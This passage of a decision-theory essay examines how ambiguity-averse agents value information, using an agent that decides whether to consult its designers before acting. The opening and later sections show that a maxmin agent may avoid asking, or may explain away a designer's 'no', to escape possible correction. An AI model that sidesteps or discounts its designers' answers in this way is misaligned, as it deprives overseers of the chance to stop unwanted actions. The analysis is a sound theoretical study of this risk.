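Under every prior, asking would at least halve the chance that the agent does something its designers do not want. If the agent acts without asking, that chance is 50%. If it asks and acts only on a yes, it carries out an unwanted plan only when the designers do not want the plan and their answer is wrong. The probability of this is ½(1 − q), which is 25% if q is 0.5 and 5% if q is 0.9.

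The agent declines because, under maxmin, it also guards against missed opportunities. If q is 0.5, there is a 25% chance that the designers correctly say no and stop an unwanted plan, which saves 4, and a 25% chance that they mistakenly say no and stop a wanted plan, which loses 10. The expected saving is 1 and the expected loss is 2.5, which gives the net loss of 1.5. The agent chooses the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest, and here the lowest expected utility comes from listening to designers whose answers may be worthless.

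An expected-utility maximiser with no chance to ask would also act at even odds, since the plan is worth 3 to it as well. The two agents differ only when they can ask. The maximiser would never give anything up to avoid an answer, whereas the maxmin agent would give up as much as 1.5 to avoid the people who might correct it. If q could be as low as 0.1, asking would lead the maxmin agent to do nothing, so avoiding the question raises the probability of an unwanted action from 0 to one half.

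### When ignoring the answer is the best policy

Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how likely each disease is and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

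They prove that the doctor cannot improve on the worst case by using the address, if the set of priors contains every joint distribution of address and disease that fits the known disease probabilities. The loss from a treatment depends only on the disease, so the treatment that is best without the address has the same expected loss under every prior in the set. The set also contains a prior under which address and disease are independent, and under that prior using the address cannot reduce the expected loss. Any policy that uses the address therefore has a worst case at least as bad as ignoring it.

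In the numerical version, there are two possible addresses, the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3, and a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the address diagnoses flu and has an expected loss of 1/3. A doctor who updates every prior on the address finds that the probability of tuberculosis could now be anything from 0 to 1, whichever address it is. She then minimizes her worst-case expected loss by tossing a fair coin between the two diagnoses, which gives an expected loss of 1/2. Using the address therefore raises her worst-case expected loss by 1/6.

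Learning the address does more harm when the disease is easier to guess. If the probability of tuberculosis were 1/100, ignoring the address would give an expected loss of 0.01, and the coin toss would still give 0.5. Before learning the address, the doctor's best policy is to diagnose flu wherever the patient lives, but afterwards she prefers to toss a coin. Grünwald and Halpern call this change of mind "time inconsistency".

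The proof works as long as address and disease are unrelated under at least one member of the set. In the unclear-answer case, that member is q = 0.5, where the answer is unrelated to what the designers want. Going ahead whatever they say is worth 3 for every q, and no way of using the answer has a higher worst-case value.

Ignoring the address has another advantage, which Grünwald and Halpern call reliability. The doctor who diagnoses flu expects to be wrong one time in three, which is correct however address and disease are related, so she can't overestimate her own performance. She loses this guarantee if the harm from a mistake also depends on the address. Even then, ignoring the address can still give the best worst-case result, as it does when mistakes are twice as harmful at one address as at the other.

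These results apply to a doctor who knows almost nothing about how address and disease are related. If she knew exactly how they were related, the set would contain a single distribution, and she should use the address. With partial knowledge, ignoring the address may or may not be best. Likewise, the maxmin agent should ignore the unclear answer if q runs from 0.5 to 0.9 but use it if q runs from 0.8 to 0.9.

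Replacing the set with a single prior that treats all possible relations between address and disease alike is not a reliable remedy. By symmetry, a doctor with such a prior correctly ignores the address at first, but Grünwald and Halpern found that a small amount of data on earlier patients can mislead her. In their example, the diseases are equally common, the address has nothing to do with them, and one kind of mistake causes 1.4 times as much loss as the other. After four earlier patients, chance patterns lead the doctor to the riskier diagnosis about 35% of the time, and her expected loss is about 14% higher than if she had ignored the address.

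This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns the value of information under the agent's own prior, whereas Grünwald and Halpern evaluated the doctor's decisions under the true distribution. If the address in their example completely determined the disease, the same doctor would diagnose every patient correctly after four earlier cases, while a doctor who ignored the address would be wrong half the time. The disadvantage of the single prior also disappears as data accumulate. A single prior may therefore be a reasonable choice for an agent that expects to ask the same designers many questions, even if that prior begins as little more than a guess.

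### Refusing information when the probabilities are known

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that the problem extends well beyond maxmin, even to decisions with known probabilities. He shows that anyone who violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition will refuse free information in some decision. Under this condition, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened, mixing two gambles with a third cannot reverse the preference between them. A person who can compare all gambles, and whose preferences are transitive and continuous, maximises expected utility exactly when she meets the condition.

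Choices like those in the Allais paradox illustrate the argument. Suppose Carol prefers a sure million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million, but also prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. These preferences violate independence, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of nothing added to both options.

Now suppose Carol must choose between the 10% and 11% gambles, and someone offers to tell her first whether the 89% event has occurred. If it has, she gets nothing whatever she chooses. If it has not, she will face a choice between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million, and she will take the million. Accepting the offer therefore gives her an 11% chance of one million. She declines because she prefers the 10% chance of five million, which she would choose without the information.

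A referee objected that this reasoning might assume dynamic consistency, the requirement that people approve in advance of the choices they will later make. Wakker replied that Carol only has to foresee that she will take the million and be unable to bind herself to do otherwise, though she may well wish she could. She is sophisticated in the same sense as the agent that foresees it will stop after a no.

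The argument assumes that the news has no side effects. It must not change what Carol wants, and she must not value it merely because it makes her decision simpler to analyse. Wakker acknowledges that this can make the argument look circular, since a defender of independence could attribute every violation to some side effect of the information. He suggests that readers may prefer to take the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, called the defence ingenious but noted that it addresses a particular formal setting. That setting treats a gamble between gambles as the single gamble that results from multiplying out the probabilities, so it does not cover someone who cares about the stages themselves.

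For decisions with unknown probabilities, Wakker replaces independence with Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcomes in some event, the preference between them should not depend on what those outcomes are. The agent in the unclear-answer case violates this principle. It can go ahead whatever the designers would say, or go ahead only if they would say yes. Both policies lead to the same action if the answer would be yes, so they differ only if it would be no. Given a no, the agent prefers doing nothing (worth 0) to going ahead (worth −2.6). But when it judges the policies as a whole, it prefers going ahead regardless (worth 3) to going ahead only on a yes (worth 1.5). Its preferences reverse as Carol's do, and it refuses the answer for the same reason.

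Wakker's result implies that every such agent would refuse free information in at least one possible decision, but not that it would refuse often. The result also assumes that the agent can compare any two options, and some rules for sets of priors drop this assumption. E-admissibility, for example, permits any option that is best under at least one prior. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this rule sometimes permits an agent to refuse free information but never requires it to. If the agent also chooses among the permitted options by their expected utility under the least informative of its priors, it must accept the information.

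## Which questions an ambiguity-averse agent wants answered

In the unclear-answer case, the agent preferred not to ask its designers whether they wanted the plan. It knew how likely they were to want it, but not how far to trust their answer. An agent that knows how reliable the answer is, but not how likely the designers are to want the plan, does want to ask. Ambiguity aversion can even make the answer worth more to this agent than to an expected-utility maximiser.

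### The unclear-intent case

The unclear-intent case has the same payoffs as before (+10, −4 and 0), but the probability p that the designers want the plan could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The designers answer correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they want the plan, and the agent knows this figure exactly, perhaps from a long record of earlier answers.

If the agent does not ask, the plan's expected utility ranges from −1.2 to 7.2. Under maxmin, the agent judges the plan by the lower figure, so it does nothing and gets 0.

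If it asks and hears a yes, Bayes' rule raises the lowest probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and the highest from 0.8 to about 0.94. The plan is now worth at least 3, so the agent acts. After a no, the probability lies between about 0.06 and 0.5, the plan's worst value is about −3.2, and the agent does nothing. Asking first is therefore worth

0.8p × 10 − 0.2(1 − p) × 4 = 8.8p − 0.8

which is lowest when p is 0.2, at 0.96. Since not asking is worth 0, the value of information is 0.96. An expected-utility maximiser with p = 0.5, the midpoint of the range, gains only 0.6 from the same answer, because it would have gone ahead without it.

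The plan is better the more likely the designers are to want it, whether the agent has heard a yes, a no or no answer yet. The worst prior is therefore p = 0.2 at every stage. The agent chooses as it would if 0.2 were its only prior, and by Good's theorem such an agent never expects to lose by asking. In the unclear-answer case, the worst reliability was 0.5 after a yes and 0.9 after a no, so the agent did not choose as it would have with any single prior.

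The table shows what the 80% answer is worth for other ranges of p.

| Range of p | Value without asking | Value of asking first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.72 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, a wider range for p makes the answer more valuable, because it lowers the value of acting without asking faster than it lowers the value of asking. Once p could be below 2/7, the agent would do nothing unless it asked, so widening the range further lowers only the value of asking and makes the answer less valuable. If p could be below 1/11, the agent would not act even after a yes.

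An agent that would otherwise do nothing can't expect to lose by asking, however little it knows about the source. With full Bayesian updating, it carries out the plan only if every updated prior gives the plan a value of at least 0. So under every prior, its expected value after each answer is at least 0, the value of doing nothing. If the reliability in the unclear-intent case ran from 0.7 to 0.9, asking would be worth 0.44. If it ran from 0.5 to 0.9, asking would be worth 0, whereas with the same range asking was worth −1.5 in the unclear-answer case, where the agent was ready to act.

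A general result explains this example. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, consider agents that do not know how probable each state is but do know how an experiment's results depend on the state. For instance, a firm may have no idea whether 10% or 20% of the public like its new product, yet know exactly how likely each survey result is in either case. If the agent can commit to a policy in advance, an experiment is worth at least as much to it as any garbling of that experiment, meaning a version with noise added, because the agent could add the noise itself. The easy half of Blackwell's theorem rests on the same argument. The result holds for maxmin, the smooth ambiguity model and several other rules.

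In the unclear-intent case, asking helps the agent only if it can commit to obeying a no. Under the regret payoffs used earlier (−4 for carrying out an unwanted plan, −10 for missing a wanted one), the agent acts without asking, with a worst value of −3.2. Acting only on a yes would improve that to −1.76, but without commitment the agent will not keep to this policy. After a no, the chance that the designers want the plan could still be as high as one half, so the worst value is −5 for doing nothing and about −3.8 for going ahead. An agent that must choose one or the other goes ahead, so asking gains it nothing.

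### Paying to learn a probability

An answer from the designers narrows the agent's uncertainty about this plan. Other information would reveal the unknown probability itself, as counting the balls in Ellsberg's urn would. Snow's *Ambiguity and the value of information* (2010) proved that the value of information that resolves ambiguity rises with the amount of ambiguity and with the person's aversion to it. The proof uses a version of the smooth ambiguity model, according to Attanasi and Montesano's *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (2010).

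Attanasi and Montesano go further and ask what someone would pay for a count she can't use. She must bet on a given colour whatever the count is, so an expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing. They show that an ambiguity-averse person would pay, because she prefers a bet with known probabilities. In their formula for someone neutral towards risk, the price is half the prize multiplied by 1 minus the sum of her weights on the two colours. For example, if the urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls and she gives each colour a weight of 0.3, she would pay up to 20 dollars when the prize is 100 dollars. Risk aversion lowers the price, because she would be paying a sure sum to swap one gamble for another that is just as risky.

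This result depends on how she values the count before she sees it. Attanasi and Montesano compare the ambiguous bet with a bet at the urn's true proportion, and they combine the equations for the two colours so that the unknown proportion cancels. An agent that applied maxmin to the proportion would reason that the count may reveal only 30 red balls, so a compulsory bet on red would still be worth 30 dollars and the agent would pay nothing for the count. It would pay only for a count it could use, for example by choosing its colour afterwards.

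Snow's result also does not hold in the table above, where the value of the answer eventually falls as the range widens. Even a perfect answer would fall in value, from 2 if p could be as low as 0.2 to 1 if it could be as low as 0.1. This happens because a maxmin agent that considers more pessimistic priors must also allow for a lower chance of a yes. *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2015) likewise reports that an agent always prefers perfect information to none, but that the value of less complete information need not rise with ambiguity aversion, or even with how detailed the information is.

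### Partial information that the agent cannot use

Partial information can also make an ambiguity-averse agent worse off when it has no decision to make. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, studies someone who already holds a bet and may receive some news before learning whether she has won.

Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow shows the effect. A bet on black-or-yellow wins with a known chance of 2/3. Suppose a maxmin agent holds this bet and someone will first tell it whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent has won. If not, it wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls, so the worst value of the bet is 0. Working backwards, the agent treats the bet as winning only if the ball is yellow, and there may be no yellow balls either. It therefore values the bet at 0 if it expects the news and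 at 2/3 if it doesn't. The value of 0 combines two worst cases that can't both be true, since the urn can't lack both black and yellow balls.

Li identifies the condition on preferences that produces this aversion and calls it Event Complementarity. For any bet and any event, there is a sure sum that the agent would find as good as the bet if it learned that the event had occurred. An altered bet pays this sum if the event occurs and otherwise pays what the original bet pays. Event Complementarity holds if the agent, before it learns anything, never prefers the altered bet to the original. In the urn, the bet on black-or-yellow is worth 0 given that the ball is not yellow, so the altered bet pays only on yellow, and the agent prefers the original.

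An agent is averse to partial information exactly when its preferences satisfy this condition. The condition is sufficient because the bet can be altered for each possible piece of news in turn. No step makes the bet better, and the final version is worth exactly what the original is worth to an agent that expects the news. Ambiguity aversion guarantees the condition for maxmin agents but not in the smooth ambiguity model, where aversion to partial information still holds for bets whose probabilities are known.

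Li's 2015 working paper describes a job candidate, Bob, who avoids websites that publish rumours about interviews. He has some idea of his overall chance of getting a good job and of the chance that the market for his field is weak. But he doesn't have much idea of his chance of getting a good job if the market is weak. Hearing that it is weak would force him to rely on the probability he knows least about.

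For the sophisticated agent of the earlier examples, it was a miscalculation to value the plan at 0.2 in the unclear-answer case by averaging the plan's worst values after each answer. Li's agent really does value the plan at 0.2 if it will hear the answer and at 3 if it won't. It cares about when news arrives, but in return it never disagrees with its own later choices. The discrepancy disappears in the unclear-intent case, where always carrying out the plan has a worst value of −1.2 whether or not the agent hears the answer.

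Li links the theory to real behaviour by citing a finding that 40% of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer declined the results of a genetic test. This is weak evidence for ambiguity aversion in particular because, according to the working paper, people also gave their emotional reaction and the test's accuracy as reasons for avoiding it.

### When the updated priors average back to the original set

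With a single prior, the updated probabilities always average back to the original one, as 0.9 and 0.1 do to 0.5 when the designers' answer is 90% reliable. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when a set of priors has the same property. We can form an average by choosing one updated prior for each possible answer and weighting each by the probability of that answer. Lim says that the set satisfies Aumann plausibility if the averages from all such choices make up exactly the original set.

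Lim's example is a government deciding whether to adopt a policy. The policy's effect in another population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. The effect at home may differ from that by up to 1 in either direction, so it lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. Suppose the government knows only this, and a study will reveal the other population's effect perfectly. Before the study, the worst average effect of adopting the policy is −1, halfway between −3 and 1. The worst effect is −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, and these also average −1.

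Now suppose the government also knows that the effect at home is exactly zero on average. Before the study, adopting the policy is worth 0. After it, the worst effect is still −3 if the result is bad and 1 if it is good, for an average of −1. But for the effect to average zero, an effect of −3 after a bad result would require +3 after a good one. The government has combined worst cases from two different priors, and none of its original priors gives an average of −1. Suppose its only choices are to adopt the policy whatever the study finds or never to adopt it, and that ties favour adoption. Then it adopts the policy when it judges by its original priors and rejects it when it judges result by result.

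If the study is right with probability r, the discrepancy is 2r − 1, so it rises from 0 for a worthless study to 1 for a perfect one. When Lim's condition fails, the general guarantee about information is lost, but not all information becomes harmful. For example, adopting the policy only after a good result from the perfect study is worth at least 0.5, which is better than always or never adopting it.

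The possible states can be grouped so that the data cannot distinguish states in the same group. One group, for example, contains all the effects at home that fit a study effect of +2. Lim proves that a set of priors satisfies the condition only if it gives each group a single probability and the choice of prior within one group does not restrict the choice within any other. The agent may still hold many priors within a group. The fact that the effect is zero on average breaks the second requirement, because it ties the effects in one group to those in the other.

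When a set has this structure, Blackwell's ranking of experiments still holds, even for an agent that can't commit in advance. Data change only the probabilities of the groups, so each option keeps the same worst expected payoff within each group. The agent values an option by averaging these fixed payoffs over the groups, so it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that treats the groups as its states. It therefore never expects to do better with a garbled answer than with the original, or by turning down a free one.

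The unclear-answer case fails the condition. The designers are equally likely to say yes or no. After a yes, the probability that they want the plan ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, and after a no it ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Averaging one value from each range can give anything from 0.3 to 0.7, but the original probability was exactly 0.5. As in the policy example, the extra values come from combining incompatible priors, in this case by assuming one reliability for a yes and another for a no.

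Suppose instead that the agent lets the reliabilities of a yes and a no vary separately, each anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Before the designers answer, the probability that they want the plan could then be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the condition holds. Asking first is still worth 1.5, but acting at once is now worth 0.2, so the value of information rises from −1.5 to 1.3. In the original case, the agent avoided the question because it knew there was exactly an even chance that the designers wanted the plan, and it would have lost the benefit of that knowledge after either answer.

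Lim's theorem does not cover the unclear-intent case, because it requires all priors to agree on the probability of each answer, and in this case the probability of a yes ranges from 0.32 to 0.68. Averaging the updated probabilities still recovers the original range, 0.2 to 0.8, for the probability that matters. The lowest updated probabilities, weighted using the lowest chance of a yes, average to 0.2, and the highest, weighted using the highest chance of a yes, average to 0.8.

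Lim concludes that an agent should apply maxmin separately for each answer only when its set of priors satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the benchmark is to evaluate whole policies before the answer arrives.

### Unclear signals and unclear conclusions

An agent may not know how likely each answer is, and it may also be unsure what to believe once it has one. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, use a separate function for the agent's attitude to each kind of uncertainty, so the two attitudes can differ. They represent partial knowledge by assigning probability to sets of possibilities, so a ball that could be green or blue counts towards "green or blue" but not towards either colour alone.

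They show that making the signals' probabilities less clear lowers the value of information exactly when the agent is averse to the first sort of ambiguity. Making the belief that follows from one signal less clear lowers it exactly when the agent is averse to the second. A designer who finds that an agent avoids questions would therefore need to know which aversion is responsible. According to Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, Wang (2024) also treats the experiment itself as uncertain, by listing the experiments that might be producing the signal. Wang then defines one ranking of information for maxmin agents and a stricter one for a much wider class of attitudes to ambiguity.

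In one of Eichberger and Pasichnichenko's examples, the agent must guess which of two urns is the true one. The first contains 6 green balls, 3 blue and 1 of unknown colour, and the second contains 2 green, 5 blue and 3 of unknown colour. The agent may see a ball from the true urn before it guesses. Each urn is equally likely, so a guess without seeing a ball is worth 0.5. For a moderately ambiguity-averse agent, seeing a ball raises the value of the guess to about 0.6, even though some of the colours are unknown.

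Seeing a ball can have negative value if there are ten more balls whose colours and urns are both unknown. Suppose an agent is so averse to ambiguity that it gives no credit for anything unresolved. Without seeing a ball, it values its guess at 1/3, the share of the balls that it knows to be in either urn. The guess's value falls to about 0.29 after a green ball and about 0.26 after a blue one. The agent would rather guess without looking, because each colour makes it consider more ways in which the unknown balls could mislead it.

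Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also prove a version of Blackwell's theorem for agents that are neutral towards unclear signals, whatever their attitude to unclear conclusions. For a signal to rank above no signal, the beliefs that follow from it must average back to the original beliefs. This condition is close to Lim's, although the two papers represent ambiguity differently. In the example with the extra balls, the beliefs that follow from either colour leave more unresolved than the original beliefs, so they can't average back to the original ones.

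### What designers' answers can settle

Lim's groups also show what an agent can't learn by asking. If designers would answer every question the agent can ask the same way under two possible intents, their answers never change the relative probability of those intents. The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's approval of paths across grass and dirt, or from her written reward. It could learn more by asking her about lava, but it has to know that lava is worth asking about. Other differences are harder to learn by asking. Designers may want a plan because it saves money or because it pleases a particular client, and say yes in both cases. If the probability that a designer who says yes is motivated by the client ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, that range stays the same after a hundred designers have said yes.

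This lasting ambiguity does not by itself discourage the agent from asking. Under Lim's condition, free answers have a value of at least 0, because they can show which group the designers' intent belongs to and do no harm within that group. But an agent may prefer to avoid answers whose meaning depends on an unknown fact about the person who gives them.

The lenient and strict reviewers from the earlier comparison of experiments are an example. The lenient reviewer errs only by approving unwanted plans, and the strict one only by rejecting wanted plans. If an agent knows there is an even chance the designers want the plan, it loses nothing by consulting either reviewer, provided it knows which one it asked.

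Now suppose the agent does not know which of the two will reply, or how likely each is. It will stop after a rejection, because a rejection from the lenient reviewer would mean the designers certainly do not want the plan. But if the reviewer is the strict one, stopping after every rejection gives up half of the wanted plans, and consulting is worth only 2.5, compared with 3 for acting at once. The anonymous verdict therefore has a value of −0.5. If the verdict comes with the reviewer's name, the agent can ignore a rejection from the strict reviewer, and consulting is again worth at least 3.

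## Updating every prior or only the best-fitting ones

The agents in the earlier examples applied Bayes' rule to every prior in their set and kept all the results, without using the answers to judge the priors themselves. But a yes is evidence for the priors that made it likely over those that made it unlikely, so an agent might drop the latter. Dropping them can change whether the agent acts on a single yes, and whether it wants to ask at all.

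Let C be the set of priors, E the event that the agent observes (such as the designers saying yes), and P(· | E) the result of updating the prior P on E. Full Bayesian updating produces the set

{ P(· | E) : P ∈ C }

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave E the highest probability, and updates those:

{ P(· | E) : P ∈ C and P(E) = max Q(E) over all Q in C }

Under both rules, the agent then applies maxmin to the updated set. They give the same result whenever all the priors assign E the same probability.

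Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, illustrates the difference with Kate, who is saving for retirement and takes her priors from three experts, who put the probability that the economy will not grow at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Kate then learns that unemployment has risen, which in this example rules out growth. If she updates every prior, the probability that the economy is shrinking ranges from 0.2 to 0.64, and the expert who thought growth likely counts as much as the others. If she uses maximum likelihood, she updates only the prior of the expert who said 11/12, which gives 0.64, and ignores the expert who said 5/6, although that forecast fit the news nearly as well.

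### One yes about a costly plan

In the unclear-intent case, the rules give different results once an unwanted plan is harmful enough. As before, the probability p that the designers want the plan lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and their answers are right 80% of the time. A wanted plan is still worth +10, but an unwanted one is now worth −20 instead of −4. The plan's expected value is therefore 30p − 20, which is zero when p is 2/3. Without an answer, the worst expected value is −14, so the agent does nothing.

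Suppose the designers say yes. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability that they want the plan then ranges from 0.5 to 0.94. The plan's worst value is −5, so the agent waits. If the agent gets a second yes, whose chance of error is independent of the first's, the range becomes 0.8 to 0.98. The worst value is then 4, so the agent acts.

A maximum-likelihood agent acts after the first yes. The probability of a yes is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest when p is 0.8, so the agent discards every other prior. Under the remaining prior, the probability that the designers want the plan is now 0.94, and the plan is worth about 8.2. After a no, the agent keeps only p = 0.2, for the same reason, and does nothing.

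Before it asks, however, the agent still holds all its priors. If it is sophisticated, it foresees that it will act on a yes, and it values that policy at

0.8p × 10 − 0.2(1 − p) × 20 = 12p − 4

The worst prior, p = 0.2, gives −1.6. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the query has a value of −1.6 and the agent would rather not ask. Under full Bayesian updating, the agent would do nothing after either answer, so a single query is worth 0.

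The earlier guarantee that an agent that would otherwise do nothing cannot expect to lose by asking therefore depends on full Bayesian updating. The maximum-likelihood agent foresees that it could react badly to a yes. If p is 0.2, half the plans that the designers approve are unwanted, but the agent stops considering that value of p once it hears the yes. With the original cost of 4, both agents would act after a yes and not after a no, so the query would be worth 0.96 to each.

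### The axioms behind each rule

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives full Bayesian updating from a condition that links choices before and after the news. If an agent would be indifferent between an option and a sure amount after learning E, then before learning E it should be indifferent between that sure amount and a plan that gives the option if E happens and the sure amount otherwise. Pires proves that a maxmin agent meets this condition exactly when it updates every prior, provided that its tastes do not change with the news and all its priors give E a positive probability.

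In the costly case, the plan is worth −5 after a yes under full updating. A composite that carries out the plan after a yes and yields −5 after a no also has a worst expected value of −5 before the answer. Under maximum likelihood, the plan is worth 8.2 after a yes, but the composite that instead yields 8.2 after a no is worth only 4 before the answer. The agent is therefore more optimistic about the plan after a yes than it was when it considered beforehand what a yes would mean.

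*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991) introduces the axiom behind maximum likelihood updating. After learning that E happened, the agent compares two options as it would have beforehand if both paid the best possible prize whenever E did not happen. Pires explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this suitably pessimistic because the agent is disappointed that E occurred. Since the agent gets the best prize if E does not happen, the worst prior is the one that makes E most probable, so the agent uses that prior after learning E.

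The agent is pessimistic about the lost prize, though, and this may make it optimistic about the choice that remains. In the costly case, the agent imagines a bonus that it would have received if the answer had been no. If the bonus is large enough, the agent's worst prior is p = 0.8, which is also the prior most favourable to the plan.

The bonus has to exceed 20 for this to work, although the plan never pays more than 10. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shows that the difficulty is general. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom characterises maximum likelihood only for a special class of maxmin preferences, those that a single non-additive probability can also represent. A non-additive probability is a set of weights that need not add up, such as 0.3 on red and 0.3 on black for Ellsberg's urn B. For maxmin preferences in general, Cheng replaces the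 best prize with one that is good enough for the options and event in question.

Within that special class, maximum likelihood coincides with the Dempster–Shafer rule, an older method of conditioning from a theory that assigns weight to sets of possibilities. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2018) illustrates this with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns weight 1/3 to red and 2/3 to "blue or green". If someone draws a ball and reports that it is not green, the whole 2/3 goes to blue. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer because "not green" is most probable if the urn holds no green balls.

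Suleymanov gives one argument against this inference and one for it. Bets on red and on blue both lose if the ball is green, so learning that it is not green arguably shouldn't change anyone's preference between them. But the report is some evidence that blue balls outnumber green ones. Maximum likelihood gives the second argument as much weight as possible, raising the value of a bet on blue from 0 to 2/3 of the prize after one draw. Full updating gives it almost no weight. The chance of blue could still be 0, so the agent still prefers red, whose chance is at least 1/3.

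Pires accepts that keeping every prior can also look extreme, since the agent still uses priors that gave a very small probability to what happened. She argues that someone cautious enough to use maxmin would not reject a prior without being sure it was wrong. Her argument is reasonable in the costly case, where a yes is only about twice as probable under the best-fitting prior as under the worst-fitting one.

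### Complete ignorance

Keeping every prior causes a problem when the set is very wide. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1 after a thousand yes answers, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 0 or 1. The plan's worst value therefore stays at −20, so the agent never acts.

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, recommends leaving such certainties out of the initial set. The set also needs a floor, since priors arbitrarily close to 0 would cause the same trouble. If every answer is yes, the agent in the costly case acts after two answers when the lowest prior is 0.2, after four when it is 0.01, and after six when it is 0.001. The floor need not be high, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice affects how long the agent waits. With two answers a year, it would act after one year if the floor were 0.2 and after three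 years if it were 0.001.

Maximum likelihood has the opposite fault. Starting from the range 0 to 1, a single yes selects p = 1, and the agent becomes certain that the designers want the plan. If it updates after each answer, no later answer can change that. If it keeps the original set and applies the rule to all the answers together, it becomes certain of whatever the majority said, even if the margin is one answer, and returns to complete ignorance after a tie.

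*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) proposes a more general rule meant to avoid these problems. The agent ranks its beliefs by how confident it is in them. When news arrives, it keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in. Both standard rules are special cases of this rule.

### The order of the answers

Whether one updates after each answer or on the whole record also matters for the narrower range. The table uses the costly case again, with p from 0.2 to 0.8, and shows, for each sequence of answers, the probability that the designers want the plan.

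| Answers, in order | Full updating | Maximum likelihood, answer by answer | Maximum likelihood, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 to 0.94: wait | 0.94: act | 0.94: act |
| yes, yes | 0.8 to 0.98: act | 0.98: act | 0.98: act |
| yes, no | 0.2 to 0.8: wait | 0.8: act | 0.2 to 0.8: wait |
| no, yes | 0.2 to 0.8: wait | 0.2: wait | 0.2 to 0.8: wait |

A yes and a no of equal reliability should cancel out, and under full updating they do, in either order. An agent that applies maximum likelihood after each answer acts if the yes came first and holds back if the no came first. This happens because the first answer leaves the agent with a single prior, the one that fits that answer best, and the second answer moves that prior back to where it started.

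Kovach calls this a primacy effect, since early information has a disproportionate influence on later beliefs. The effect can arise whenever an agent discards priors as information arrives, because a prior that fits the first piece of information badly may fit all of it well. An agent that keeps every prior never shows this effect.

Applying maximum likelihood to the whole record also avoids this problem. "Yes, no" has a probability of 0.16 whatever p is, so the agent discards nothing. But the agent must remember its initial set of priors and every answer since, and be willing to readmit priors it had rejected. A machine that keeps a log can do this easily, but it is harder to see how an agent could undo an action it took after the first yes.

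### Doubt about the source

Dropping the priors that fit the answer less well does not prevent dilation in the unclear-answer case, even though the agent loses by asking only because it considers too many possibilities after the answer. Half the answers in that case are yes for every reliability q from 0.5 to 0.9, so every prior fits the answer equally well and maximum likelihood discards none of them. With the original payoffs (+10 and −4), the agent still stops after a no, and the query still has a value of −1.5. Cheng works through an example of this form and finds that updating every prior and updating only the best-fitting ones coincide when the known probability is exactly one half.

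The coincidence is easily broken, and the resulting behaviour is not obviously better. Suppose the known probability that the designers want the plan is 0.6. The probability of a no is then 0.6 − 0.2q, which is highest when q is 0.5. A maximum-likelihood agent that hears a no therefore concludes that the source is worthless, leaves the probability at 0.6 and carries out the plan. If it had heard a yes, it would have concluded that the same source was 90% reliable.

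The answer doesn't change what such an agent does, so the query is worth 0 to it, compared with −2.2 for an agent that updates every prior and stops after a no. But the first agent avoids that loss by explaining away a no, the only answer that could have stopped it. Suleymanov describes a similar effect as a cause of confirmation bias, in which someone who suspects that a source is biased against her view takes contrary evidence as a sign of that bias.

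The bias becomes permanent if the agent updates after each answer. After one "no", it keeps only q = 0.5, under which answers carry no information, so it ignores every later "no". If it instead considers two "no" answers together, from equally reliable designers who err independently, it stops, because two matching answers are most probable if the designers are 90% reliable.

With a known probability below one half, the maximum-likelihood agent distrusts a yes and believes a no. These readings of the answers are also the worst cases for the plan, so the agent's evaluations match those of an agent that updates every prior. Cheng's example shows this more generally. If the probability is 0.4, both agents stop after a no, and the query is worth −0.8 to both.

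### Likelihood thresholds

An obvious compromise is to drop only the priors that fit the evidence much worse than the best one. The agent picks a threshold λ between 0 and 1 and keeps a prior P if

P(E) ≥ λ × max Q(E) over all Q in C

A threshold of 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) use a rule of this kind because they think standard Bayesian models describe people who are "implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments". In their model, an agent's confidence changes with its beliefs, and growing confidence can lead investors to buy more shares even when a Bayesian model predicts no such trend.

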